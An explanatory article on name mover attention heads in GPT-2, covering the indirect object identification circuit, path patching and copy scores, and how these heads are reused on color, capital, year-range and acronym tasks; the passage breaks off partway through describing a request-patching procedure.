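# Name mover heads beyond indirect object identification: reuse across tasks, model sizes and training

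## What is a name mover head, and what counts as reusing one?

A name mover head is an attention head, a component of the transformer networks behind most language models. It attends to a person's name earlier in a text and raises the probability of that name as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described three such heads in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They found the heads while tracing how the model completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behavior by the computations of its parts.

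Three heads that a small model uses on one artificial type of sentence would be of limited interest if every task and model used different mechanisms. Researchers have therefore looked for the same heads on other tasks and for similar heads in other models. Whether they have found them depends partly on what "the same" means, which depends on how a head works.

### The residual stream and the attention head

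A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary; the higher the logit, the more probable the token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can use one component's output to estimate how much that component raised or lowered a given token's logit.

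Each layer of GPT-2 has a set of attention heads and an MLP, a feed-forward block that works on one token position at a time. Only the heads move information between positions. They run in parallel, and each adds its result to the stream separately. What a head adds at position i is

h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · OV · x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and OV is a matrix that training has fixed. The attention shares at each position add up to 1. They come from another fixed matrix, QK, which scores how well a "query" computed from x(i) matches a "key" computed from x(j).

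The query-key part of a head determines where it attends, and the output-value (OV) part determines what it writes. Suppose a head's OV matrix raises the logit of any name by 5 when the head attends fully to that name. If the head gives 0.6 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", it adds 3.0 to Mary's logit and 0.5 to John's, a margin of 2.5 for "Mary". If the two attention shares were swapped, the same OV matrix would favor "John" by 2.5.

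Later heads read a residual stream that earlier heads have changed, so an earlier head can alter a later head's queries, keys or values (the content the later head passes on). Altering the queries or keys changes where the later head attends, but not its OV matrix.

### One sentence through GPT-2 Small

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates and 100 single-token first names. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 Small assigned a higher probability to the indirect object than to the repeated subject 99.3% of the time.

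Copying alone does not solve indirect object identification, because the copying head also needs information about which name to ignore. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a toy model with one layer and a single head gave each of the two names in its prompt a probability of about 0.5. The paper traces this failure to the query-key side, because the head's OV matrix copied names well but its attention fell about equally on both.

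In GPT-2 Small, earlier heads supply that information. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In the usual notation, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

| Type of head | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
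| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | varies by head |

The model detects the repeated name at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend instead to "went", the word after the first "John", which they find because previous token heads have recorded there that the preceding word was "John". Both groups mainly write information about the position of the earlier "John". Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. Changing the position information reduced the model's preference for "Mary"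 nearly as much as altering the inhibition heads directly, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position had almost no effect.

The inhibition heads at the final "to" give, on average, about half of their attention to the second "John". They copy the pointer from there into the residual stream at "to", where the name movers form their queries. The name movers then attend less to the first "John". The signal contains both the position and the name to avoid, and the position has more than twice the effect.

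The name movers, heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, come last. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and their OV matrices turn that attention into a higher logit for "Mary". Other heads determine which name they copy. When Wang and colleagues reversed both parts of the inhibition signal, the name movers attended to "John" and copied that instead. A head that copies whatever other heads direct it to could in principle serve many tasks, which is why the question of reuse arose for these heads in particular.

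The negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, a behavior that later work explains as copy suppression. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages taken over prompts with unrelated names. They expected the behavior to collapse, but the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%. Other heads now did the copying, and Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like the regular name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two favor the subject.

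Wang and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to keep spare heads because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) give an explanation that doesn't require any spare to switch on. They gradually changed a signal from full strength (λ = 1) through zero to full reversal (λ = −1) and measured what later components contributed at each setting. The contributions fell close to a straight line, E(λ) = own + γλ, with a fixed slope γ. For example, a head with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the intact model, working mildly against the right answer, and +0.2 when the signal is removed. It looks like a spare that has switched on, but its response to the signal was there all along. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all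 with a negative slope. On either account, a small loss after ablation is poor evidence that the ablated head was doing little.

The 26 heads form a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of a model's behavior on a task. With all other heads ablated, this circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary". The circuit is an incomplete explanation, however. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although removing all the MLPs after the first layer makes GPT-2 Small fail at IOI. Researchers still use the circuit as a reference case. IOI appears as a standard benchmark in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the same three name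 movers and four inhibition heads.

### Logit difference, path patching and copy score

Studies of name movers in other settings lean on three measurements that Wang and colleagues used.

Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" 12, the difference is 3, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John" (e³ ≈ 20). GPT-2 Small averages 3.56 on IOI. Adding 2 to both logits leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure separates the choice between the two names from the general tendency to predict a name. It also leaves out every other word. If "the" had a logit of 16, the model would most likely continue with "the", but the logit difference would still be 3. A head that promotes both names equally adds nothing to the logit difference, however strongly it copies.

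Path patching deals with a different problem. Changing a head's output alters everything downstream of it, so a drop in logit difference does not reveal whether the head acted on the answer directly or through other heads. Path patching isolates the route from one "sender" head to one "receiver", which may be the final logits or, say, the queries of the name movers. It needs an original prompt and a contrasting one. Wang and colleagues made the contrast by putting three unrelated names into the same sentence, so that no name repeats. The model then runs four times:

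1. Run the contrasting prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run the original prompt and store every output again.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from run 1 and all other heads frozen at their values from run 2. The MLPs recompute freely. Store the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the stored value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and read off the logit difference.

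Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3.0. Patching an inhibition head's direct route to the logits lowers it to 2.9, and patching the same head's route to the name movers' queries lowers it to 2.1. The head then has a direct effect of 0.1 and an effect of 0.9 through the name movers, as one would expect of a head that steers other heads. Patching a name mover's direct route to the logits would instead cause a large drop, which is how heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 were first noticed.

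Whether patching detects a head's effect depends on which prompts are contrasted. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, illustrate the method with two prompts that contain the same two names and differ only in which one repeats. A head that detects only that some name is repeated would give the same output on both prompts, so patching between them would show no effect. Patching would show an effect for the same head if the contrasting prompt used three unrelated names.

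The copy score tests only the output-value (OV) half of a head. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits, which simulates the head attending only to that name. The copy score is the share of names for which the name itself is among the five tokens with the highest logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

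The copy score calculation assumes full attention to the name, so it leaves out the head's query-key half. A head could have a copy score of 96% but never copy a name in practice because it spends all its attention on the first token of every prompt. Finding out where a head attends requires measuring its attention on real prompts. Wang and colleagues did this for the name movers and found that the more attention one of these heads gave to a name, the more strongly it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

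Later papers vary in how strictly they use the copy score. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. They counted a head as a name mover if its copy score was at least 10% and patching it reduced the logit difference. The 10% threshold is low, so the classification depends heavily on the patching condition.

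What counts as copying is also somewhat arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues tried to measure it by the share of positive eigenvalues in a head's full token-to-token matrix. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own logits. They acknowledged that a matrix can pass this test and still lower the logits of particular tokens. They also described heads in somewhat larger models that carry over the gender, number or tense of a nearby word without reproducing the word. The copy score would miss such heads. And since Wang and colleagues computed that score on names, a head that scores high may not copy colors or variable names.

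### Three claims that "reuse" can mean

A claim of reuse may mean that the same head performs the same function on two tasks within a single model. In this case the index is enough to identify the head, because head 15.14 of GPT-2 Medium has the same weights whatever the prompt. To support the claim, a researcher needs path patching results showing that the head directly affects the answer on both tasks, and evidence that it does so in the same way, by attending to the right token and promoting it. Merullo and colleagues gathered this kind of evidence for 15.14 and several nearby heads, which copy names on IOI and color words on a question about colored objects.

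Showing that a head is reused takes more than finding it in both circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks share most of their components even across unrelated tasks, so an overlap means little until it is compared with what chance or general usefulness would produce. A shared head may also do different jobs in the two tasks. Induction heads, for example, are best known for predicting the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, but in the original IOI circuit their output serves as a pointer for the inhibition heads.

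Wang and colleagues found an early hint that the copying heads work outside IOI. On sequences of random tokens that repeat halfway through, most of the regular and backup name movers directly raised the logit of the correct next token, while the negative name movers lowered it. Random tokens are mostly not names, so the heads' role does not seem limited to names. However, this result alone does not show how each head produced its effect.

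The second claim is that heads with the same role exist in different models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so head 9.9 in one model need not have the same function as head 9.9 in another, even if the models share an architecture and training data. Heads in separately trained models therefore have to be matched by role, and Trott takes shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The heads may also be similar in relative depth, in when they appear during training, in their relations with other components, or in the geometry of their weights.

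In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how closely heads correspond between training runs. They trained small GPT-style models from different random starting points, up to 50 times per configuration, and paired each head with the head in the same layer of another run that had the most similar attention patterns. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, and the middle layers were the least stable. This comparison covers only where heads attend, while the copy score covers only what they write. Identifying a name mover in a new model requires evidence of both, plus path patching that shows the head directly affects the answer.

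The third claim is that the algorithm is reused, which can be true even if different heads carry it out. Supporting this claim requires evidence that heads that detect repetition feed heads that inhibit, and that these steer heads that copy. Finding a few heads with high copy scores shows only that the last step is available. Tigges and colleagues tested the links by measuring how much of the total effect at each step came from heads of the expected type. For example, if all earlier heads together shift the logit difference by 2.0 through the name movers, and the identified inhibition heads account for 1.5 of that, the share is 75%. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 stopped acting as a name mover partway through training, but the shares for the three steps stayed stable, so the algorithm persisted without it.

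Two tasks can also share mover heads when part of the surrounding circuit differs. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium uses largely the same mover heads on the colored objects task as on indirect object identification (IOI). On IOI, inhibition heads rule out the wrong answer, whereas on colored objects, content gatherer heads bring information about the question to the final position and direct the mover heads toward the right answer.

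## Do the heads that copy names also copy colors?

Merullo and colleagues (ICLR 2024) found that in GPT-2 Medium, most of the heads that copy names also copy colors. On the color task, however, different heads control what gets copied, and they do it poorly, so the model answers only about half of the questions correctly. When the researchers manually redirected the attention of four heads, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

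GPT-2 Small was too weak at the color task, so Merullo and colleagues studied both circuits in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first had to find the IOI circuit again in this model. GPT-2 Medium ranked the right name above the other on all 1,000 IOI prompts, and using path patching, they found all the types of head known from GPT-2 Small. The mover heads include 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. The inhibition heads are 12.3, 13.4 and a third listed as 13.13 in the paper's main text and as 13.14 in its path patching results.

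### The colored objects task

The color questions are a simplified version of a task from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Every prompt consists of one worked example followed by the test question. A prompt in this format would be:

"Q: On the table, I see a brown mug, a yellow leash, and a red ball. What color is the leash? A: Yellow Q: On the table, there is a purple bowl, a green pen, and a black envelope. What color is the bowl? A:"

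The right answer is purple. Merullo and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts from 17 kinds of household object and eight colors. Each list had three different objects, each in a different color. GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colors in the test question, so the worked example was enough to show what kind of answer to give. It chose the right color 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. That is about as well as a model would do if it found the answer to a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest.

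The wording has little in common with IOI, but both tasks require the model to select one of several candidate words and copy it, and in both a repeated word provides the clue. The repeated word in IOI ("John") is itself a wrong answer, while the repeated word in the prompt above ("bowl") helps identify the right answer.

For path patching, the researchers paired each prompt with a copy that asked about a different object, such as the pen instead of the bowl. The logit difference is then the score for purple minus the score for green. The answer to both prompts is a color, so the resulting circuit shows how GPT-2 Medium chooses among three colors, but not why it answers with a color at all.

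### How GPT-2 Medium picks a color

Path patching works backward from the answer, so the first heads it identifies are the ones that copy. Head 15.14 contributes 28% of the logit difference on colors and head 16.15 contributes 13%, followed by heads 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. All five are also mover heads on IOI, but their order of importance differs, and 18.5 matters much more for names than for colors.

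Merullo and colleagues also checked that these heads do the same thing on both tasks. At the final position, the movers attend to the color words in the test question. The more a head attends to a color, the more strongly its output points in the direction of that color's embedding, the vector that represents the word. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input words and score output words, so writing in that direction raises the color's logit. The plots for names show a similar pattern, with attention on the indirect object instead of a color. Because the comparison covers both attention and output, it is good evidence of reuse in the strict sense.

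Mover head 19.15 is oversensitive to "brown" and, to a lesser extent, "orange". It attends to "brown" and promotes it even when the word appears only in the worked example, which causes a large share of the model's errors.

When Merullo and colleagues patched into the movers' queries, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 had the largest effect, and 13.3 had a smaller one. From the final position, these heads attend mostly to the object named in the question ("bowl") and to the word "color". They are content gatherer heads, a term from earlier work on how Chinchilla, a much larger model, answers multiple-choice questions.

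If the content gatherers are the only source of information about which object the question is about, the movers should copy a color at random without them. Merullo and colleagues tested this by blocking the content gatherers' attention from the final position to the words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to the one-in-three chance level. Blocking the same attention in three randomly chosen heads from the same layers caused no loss, with accuracy averaging 49.9% over three such selections.

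Blocking attention to "bowl" alone brought accuracy down to about chance, as did replacing the content gatherers' output with zero. Blocking attention to "color" did not lower accuracy. The worked example also shows that the answer should be a color, so this result does not settle whether attending to "color" is useful.

The average hides an effect of word order. Blocking moved the movers' attention from the right color to the wrong ones when the right color came first or third in the list, but not when it came second. So without the content gatherers, the choice is roughly random over the whole dataset but still depends on position within a single prompt.

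The circuit first detects the repeated object. Merullo and colleagues patched into the content gatherers' values at the position of "bowl" in the question and found duplicate token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3. These attend from the second "bowl" to the first one or to the token after it. The researchers separately confirmed the heads' types by running them on repeated sequences of random tokens. The content gatherers then carry the resulting pointer to the final position. The color comes just before the object it describes, but the paper does not trace how a pointer to "bowl" leads the movers to "purple".

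The table compares the two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, listing examples of each type of head.

| Step | IOI | Colored objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate token and induction heads, including 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9, find the earlier mention of the name | Largely the same heads find the earlier mention of the object |
| Steer the movers | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 mark the name to avoid | Content gatherers 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 indicate the object in question |
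| Copy the answer | 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 | The same five heads, with 15.14 the strongest |
| Lower a wrong answer | 19.1 lowers the repeated name | 19.1 has almost no effect |
| Right answers | 100% | 49.6% |

Merullo and colleagues measured the overlap by taking the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching for each task. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads, of which 25 belong to both (a Jaccard similarity of 78%). Only IOI uses the three inhibition heads and head 19.1, and only the color task uses the three content gatherers. Li and Subramani found high overlaps even between unrelated tasks, so the evidence on what each head attends to and writes is more informative than the percentage.

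How cleanly the heads fall into three roles is less certain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists the color circuit as 27 heads: 11 movers, seven content gatherers and nine duplicate token or induction heads. Head 18.5, which Merullo and colleagues name among the movers, is missing from the list. (One caption there gives the model as GPT-2 XL, but the indices match GPT-2 Medium.)

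The same paper tests published groupings of heads by swapping weights between pairs of heads. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their query-key or output-value matrices should barely change the model's predictions. The size of the change is used as the distance between the two heads, and a silhouette score measures how well the groups separate. For each head, let a be the average distance to the other heads in its group and b the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. For example, if a = 0.49 and b = 0.50, the score is 0.02.

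The published grouping of the color circuit scored 0.02, the lowest of five tasks, compared with 0.21 for IOI in GPT-2 Small. Random groupings of the color heads scored −0.28, so the three roles do reflect some real structure, but two heads with the same label are hardly more interchangeable than two with different labels. This may be partly because the 11 movers are spread from layer 10 to layer 21, and heads that far apart read quite different residual streams. The low score is a reason to treat "mover" as a description of what a head does on these prompts, without assuming that one mover could replace another.

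### The inhibition heads and head 19.1

Merullo and colleagues looked at what the four heads that drop out of the circuit do on the colors task.

The inhibition heads are active but do not help. They attend to the answer in the worked example ("Yellow") and to all three colors in the test question, with no preference for the two wrong colors. Because their inhibition signal covers every candidate, it cannot help the mover heads choose among them. The signal even does slight harm, since replacing these heads' output with their output from the contrasting prompt improved the logit difference by about 1 to 3%.

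Head 19.1 is the negative mover head of GPT-2 Medium. It attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score, whereas its counterparts in GPT-2 Small lower the score of the right name. In the sentence about Mary and John, head 19.1 lowers the score of "John" while the movers raise the score of "Mary". In path patching on IOI, it affected the logit difference more than any other head.

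Head 19.1 attends to a different name than the movers do, so it needs different information in its query. Patching into that query supported this, since the heads with the most influence on it were 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, which are mostly not the heads that influence the movers. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Medium's larger size may let it keep the two signals apart, but a comparison of two models cannot establish that.

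Head 19.1 is almost inactive on the color task, contributing about 1% of the logit difference. It typically gives less than 5% of its attention to the test colors and the answer in the worked example. Most of the rest goes to the first token of the prompt, which researchers often interpret as a sign that a head is inactive. The little attention it gives to the worked example's answer might help keep the model from repeating that answer.

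### Repairing the color circuit

GPT-2 Medium always picks one of the three test colors, but often the wrong one. Its mover heads evidently find the candidates but often fail to single out the right one, a problem that inhibition heads solve on IOI. Merullo and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the inhibition heads and head 19.1 behaved on colors as they do on names.

They ran the model on each color prompt and overwrote these heads' attention at the final position. In the example, they set each head's attention to half on "green" and half on "black". They left the heads' output-value matrices unchanged, and all later components computed their outputs normally. The net gain in the table is the change in the number of correct answers out of 1,000.

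| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | – |
| 19.1 only | 78.1% | 285 |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% | 319 |
| All four | 93.7% | 441 |

The full intervention corrected 441 of the 504 wrong answers and made no right answer wrong. The gains from the two partial interventions add up to 604, which is more than the 504 errors, so the two must correct many of the same prompts.

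The result for head 19.1 alone is the least surprising. Suppose that this head lowers a token's logit by 4 when it attends fully to that token. If it is made to split its attention equally between "green" and "black", it lowers each of their logits by 2 and doesn't change the logit of the correct answer, "purple". This directly penalizes the wrong answers, so it would raise accuracy even if the rest of the model shared no mechanism with IOI.

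The inhibition heads are a better test because on IOI they act mainly through other heads. Still, some of the accuracy improvement could come from a direct penalty like that of head 19.1, because head 12.3 also directly lowers the scores of the tokens it attends to on both tasks. After the intervention, the running score for the right answer did jump at layer 12, head 12.3's layer.

Merullo and colleagues therefore measured how the intervention changed the movers on the 496 prompts that the unmodified model answered correctly. The movers' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%. Their logit attribution, the amount by which their own outputs favor the right answer, roughly tripled, with especially large gains in heads 16.15 and 19.15. A head's output reaches only later layers, so head 19.1 cannot have affected movers up to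 layer 19, and the changes in those movers must come from the inhibition heads.

The researchers also compared heads across the whole model, excluding the four they had altered. The heads whose logit attribution rose most tended to be those with the largest direct effect on the answer before the intervention, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean an identical ranking). Some correlation is expected whenever an intervention amplifies the existing movers, since a head with almost no effect has little to amplify. Still, the result indicates that the improvement came largely through the heads that were already copying colors.

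Together, these measurements support the conclusion that the movers respond to inhibition when copying colors, much as they do when copying names. They could have failed to respond to the inhibition heads' signal, since those heads were reading color words in a question-and-answer prompt.

To force attention onto the two wrong colors, the experimenters had to know which color was right, and they gave the model that information. Since the model always answers with one of the three test colors, marking two as wrong identifies the third. The 93.7% accuracy therefore measures how well the later heads use a correct signal, not how well GPT-2 Medium can answer color questions. The experiment also does not show that the model uses inhibition on this task unaided. Merullo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. A stricter baseline would have forced the attention of random heads in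 layers 12 and 13 onto the wrong colors, to measure how much of the gain is specific to inhibition heads.

### When inhibition happens unaided

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, found a task beyond IOI on which inhibition heads are active without intervention, though in GPT-2 Small. The prompts name several objects and then name all but one again in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. If a prompt lists a towel, a sock and a shirt and then mentions the shirt and the towel, the answer is the sock. The inhibition heads attended strongly to the repeated objects and inhibited them. In ordinary web text, they were active mainly in lists and other places where a repetition would be out of place.

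*Talking Heads* also suggests why a signal known from names might work for other words. The researchers split the output-value matrix of each inhibition head into 64 parts, each able to write along only one direction in the residual stream. Usually, one or two of these parts carried most of the signal to mover head 9.9. On IOI prompts, they then replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a chosen point along one of these directions. Although the head then passed on nothing from the sentence, this replacement could switch the mover's attention between the first name and the second. Which name the mover avoided depended on the order of the names, not their identity. A signal that means "avoid the first candidate" would work equally well for colors, but it has not yet been shown that the inhibition heads of GPT-2 Medium use the same signal.

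With longer lists, Merullo and colleagues had to adjust three inhibition heads together to direct the mover head to a chosen object. Setting the combined signal according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. Accuracy on eight-object lists rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on four-object lists. These gains, like the repaired color circuit, depend on the experimenters knowing the answer. The inhibition heads' activity on unmodified prompts is better evidence that GPT-2 Small uses inhibition outside IOI, because it doesn't depend on that knowledge.

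Merullo and colleagues suspect that the order of the layers keeps GPT-2 Medium from inhibiting the wrong colors by itself. The inhibition heads can single out the wrong colors only after the model has established which object the question is about, and the content gatherers may not finish delivering that information in time. The layer numbers are consistent with this explanation. Heads 11.6 and 11.7 come just before the first inhibition head, 12.3, and head 12.15 is in the same layer as 12.3, so its output cannot reach 12.3. A deeper model might avoid the problem by finishing the content gathering earlier or by having more inhibition heads in later layers. The researchers present these ideas as speculation and did not test them.

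The structure of the task suggests another explanation, compatible with the first. On IOI and on the lists with a missing object, every word the model must avoid has already appeared twice, so it can find the wrong answers by detecting repetition. In a color question, the only repeated word from the list is the object being asked about, so repetition doesn't identify the wrong colors. To inhibit "green" and "black", the model would first have to work out that they belong to the pen and the envelope, and by then it would have nearly all the information it needs to copy "purple" directly.

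## Which other tasks use the same heads?

Some of the same heads also help produce the answer on tasks less similar to IOI than the color task, but they make up a much smaller part of the circuit. To name capital cities, GPT-2 Medium uses four heads that also copy names and colors. GPT-2 Small completes acronyms with one of its three name movers and one backup name mover. In larger models, researchers have found heads that many retrieval tasks share, but they apparently haven't checked whether these heads act as name movers on IOI.

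### Capital cities and year ranges in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits in GPT-2 Medium to compare with the 78% overlap between IOI and colored objects. In the world capitals task, the model completes sentences like "The capital of France is". The answer isn't in the prompt, so the model must recall it from training. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number from 33 to 99 would make sense.

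Seven heads (14.7, 15.0, 16.2, 19.15, 20.6, 20.12 and 21.12) attend from the final "is" to the country and raise the logit of its capital. Heads 16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12 are also movers on IOI and colored objects, so the paper counts four shared movers out of seven. However, its description of the circuit lists only five of the seven as movers, which would make the overlap four out of five. Seven heads drawn at random from the model's 384 would include, on average, about 0.5 of the 25 heads that IOI and colored objects share, so chance is an unlikely explanation for an overlap of four. Heads 15.14 and 17.4, which are among the main movers for names and colors, also contribute to predicting the capital, but less.

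The earlier part of the circuit is quite different. A capitals prompt mentions only one country, so no second candidate competes for the movers' attention. Patching had its largest effect on the movers' values, the content they read at "France". That content depends on nine MLPs, especially the first one in the model, which build a representation of the country. The heads then write "Paris" while attending to "France", so the term "copying" applies only loosely. With the nine MLPs included, the capitals circuit has 16 components and shares only four of them (25%) with the other two circuits.

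The overlap is smaller still on greater-than, where MLPs in the last third of the model do most of the numerical comparison. Of the 18 components in this circuit, four (22%) also belong to the color circuit and three (17%) to the IOI circuit. Induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9 belong to all three circuits. They can find the "32" in "1732" because it followed an earlier "17". (Head 9.9 of GPT-2 Medium is unrelated to the name mover 9.9 of GPT-2 Small.) The fourth component shared with the color circuit is head 14.14, a mover on colored objects. It also attends to the "32", but promoting that number would give an answer just outside the valid range. Instead, later MLPs use its output to work out the answer. Elsewhere, the paper lists 14.14 among the strongest movers on IOI, so the IOI overlap could just as well be four.

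Each of these percentages is the number of shared components divided by the size of one circuit. The overlap between capitals and IOI would be only about 10% (4 of 41 components) if measured by Jaccard similarity, as the 78% for IOI and colored objects was.

In another appendix of the same paper, Merullo and colleagues write that capitals and greater-than had "virtually no overlap" with the IOI circuit. They were comparing whole circuits, based on preliminary work in which they had not path patched the full circuit of any further task. The count of four in seven covers only the heads at the last step of a circuit they did trace. Both statements can be roughly right, because the capitals circuit shares little with the IOI circuit before the step that delivers the answer and a good deal at that step. The traced circuits are the better guide, and they show more than "virtually no" overlap.

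### Acronyms in GPT-2 Small

The capitals and greater-than results come from GPT-2 Medium, whose movers are counterparts of the original name movers. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studies GPT-2 Small, so its results can be compared with the original IOI circuit head by head.

Their prompts look like "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should continue with "W", "V" and "Z", one token at a time. They generated 800 such prompts from common nouns in unusual combinations, so that the model could not have memorized the acronyms. GPT-2 Small does the task well. On average, the logit of the correct letter is 2.22 higher than that of the strongest wrong letter.

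To find the responsible heads, García-Carrasco and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on an altered prompt and lets everything downstream change. They altered the prompts in three ways. For the third letter of the example, they would replace "Zipper", "Wreck Vibe", or the letters "WV" that the model had already produced. Each change removes one kind of information, which helps show which heads carry it.

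García-Carrasco and colleagues identified heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 by replacing the current word ("Zipper"). At the position where the model predicts the next letter, these "letter mover heads" attend more to the capital letter of the current word than to the other capitals. García-Carrasco and colleagues also examined what the heads write, using only the weights. In the combined output of the four heads, attending to a capital letter with a space before it raises the logit of the same letter without the space, which is the token needed for the acronym. This pattern is faint for head 8.11 alone.

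The full circuit contains four more heads. The researchers replaced the outputs of all heads with averages and then restored them one at a time. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to 2, and restoring all eight heads returned the model to its normal performance.

García-Carrasco and colleagues did not compare their heads with those in the IOI circuit, but both sets of head indices refer to the same model, so they can be compared directly.

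| Head | Role on acronyms | Role on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| 8.11 | Letter mover, with the largest effect | None |
| 9.9 | Letter mover | Name mover |
| 10.10 | Letter mover | Backup name mover |
| 11.4 | Letter mover | None |
| 5.8 | Brings information about the previous word to the final position | Induction head |
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token heads | Previous token heads |
| 1.0 | Previous token head | None |

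Five of the eight heads are in the IOI circuit, compared with an average of 1.4 for eight heads picked at random. Among the letter movers, one is a name mover and one is a backup name mover. The other two name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, are not among the eight, and the most important letter mover has no role in IOI. So GPT-2 Small reuses individual heads here, but not the three name movers as a group.

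The evidence for head 9.9 is good but less complete than that for head 15.14 of GPT-2 Medium. Activation patching, unlike path patching, does not isolate a head's direct effect on the answer. The clear copying pattern comes from the sum of four heads, so it is unclear how much 9.9 contributes. Heads 9.9 and 10.10 also attend strongly to the end of the previous word, probably because they help carry information about the previous letter as well.

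The inhibition heads are not part of the acronym circuit, so something else must direct the letter movers to the right word. For the second and third letters, they can use the letter the model has just produced, but for the first letter they depend on position. Earlier heads attend less to the first token of the text from later positions, which gives a rough measure of a word's position. When García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped those attention values between the first and third words, along with the words' position embeddings, the average prediction changed from the first word's letter to the third's. As in the colored objects task, the model can direct a shared copying head in different ways.

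### Request-patching across many tasks and models

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, so studies that do it cover only a few tasks. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied more tasks in less detail. They assembled 15 retrieval tasks, including questions about stories, translation, factual recall and Python code, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Every prompt combines a context, such as a story, with a request, such as a question about the story.

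Their main experiment, request-patching, exchanges the residual stream between two prompts. Suppose prompt A tells a story about Christopher in Valencia and asks for the city. Prompt B tells a story about Michael, an architect in Cusco, and asks for his job. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on prompt A and store the residual stream at the last position, at a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on prompt B and, at the same layer, overwrite the residual stream at the last position with the stored one. Leave all earlier positions unchanged.
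3. Let the remaining layers finish and read off the answer.

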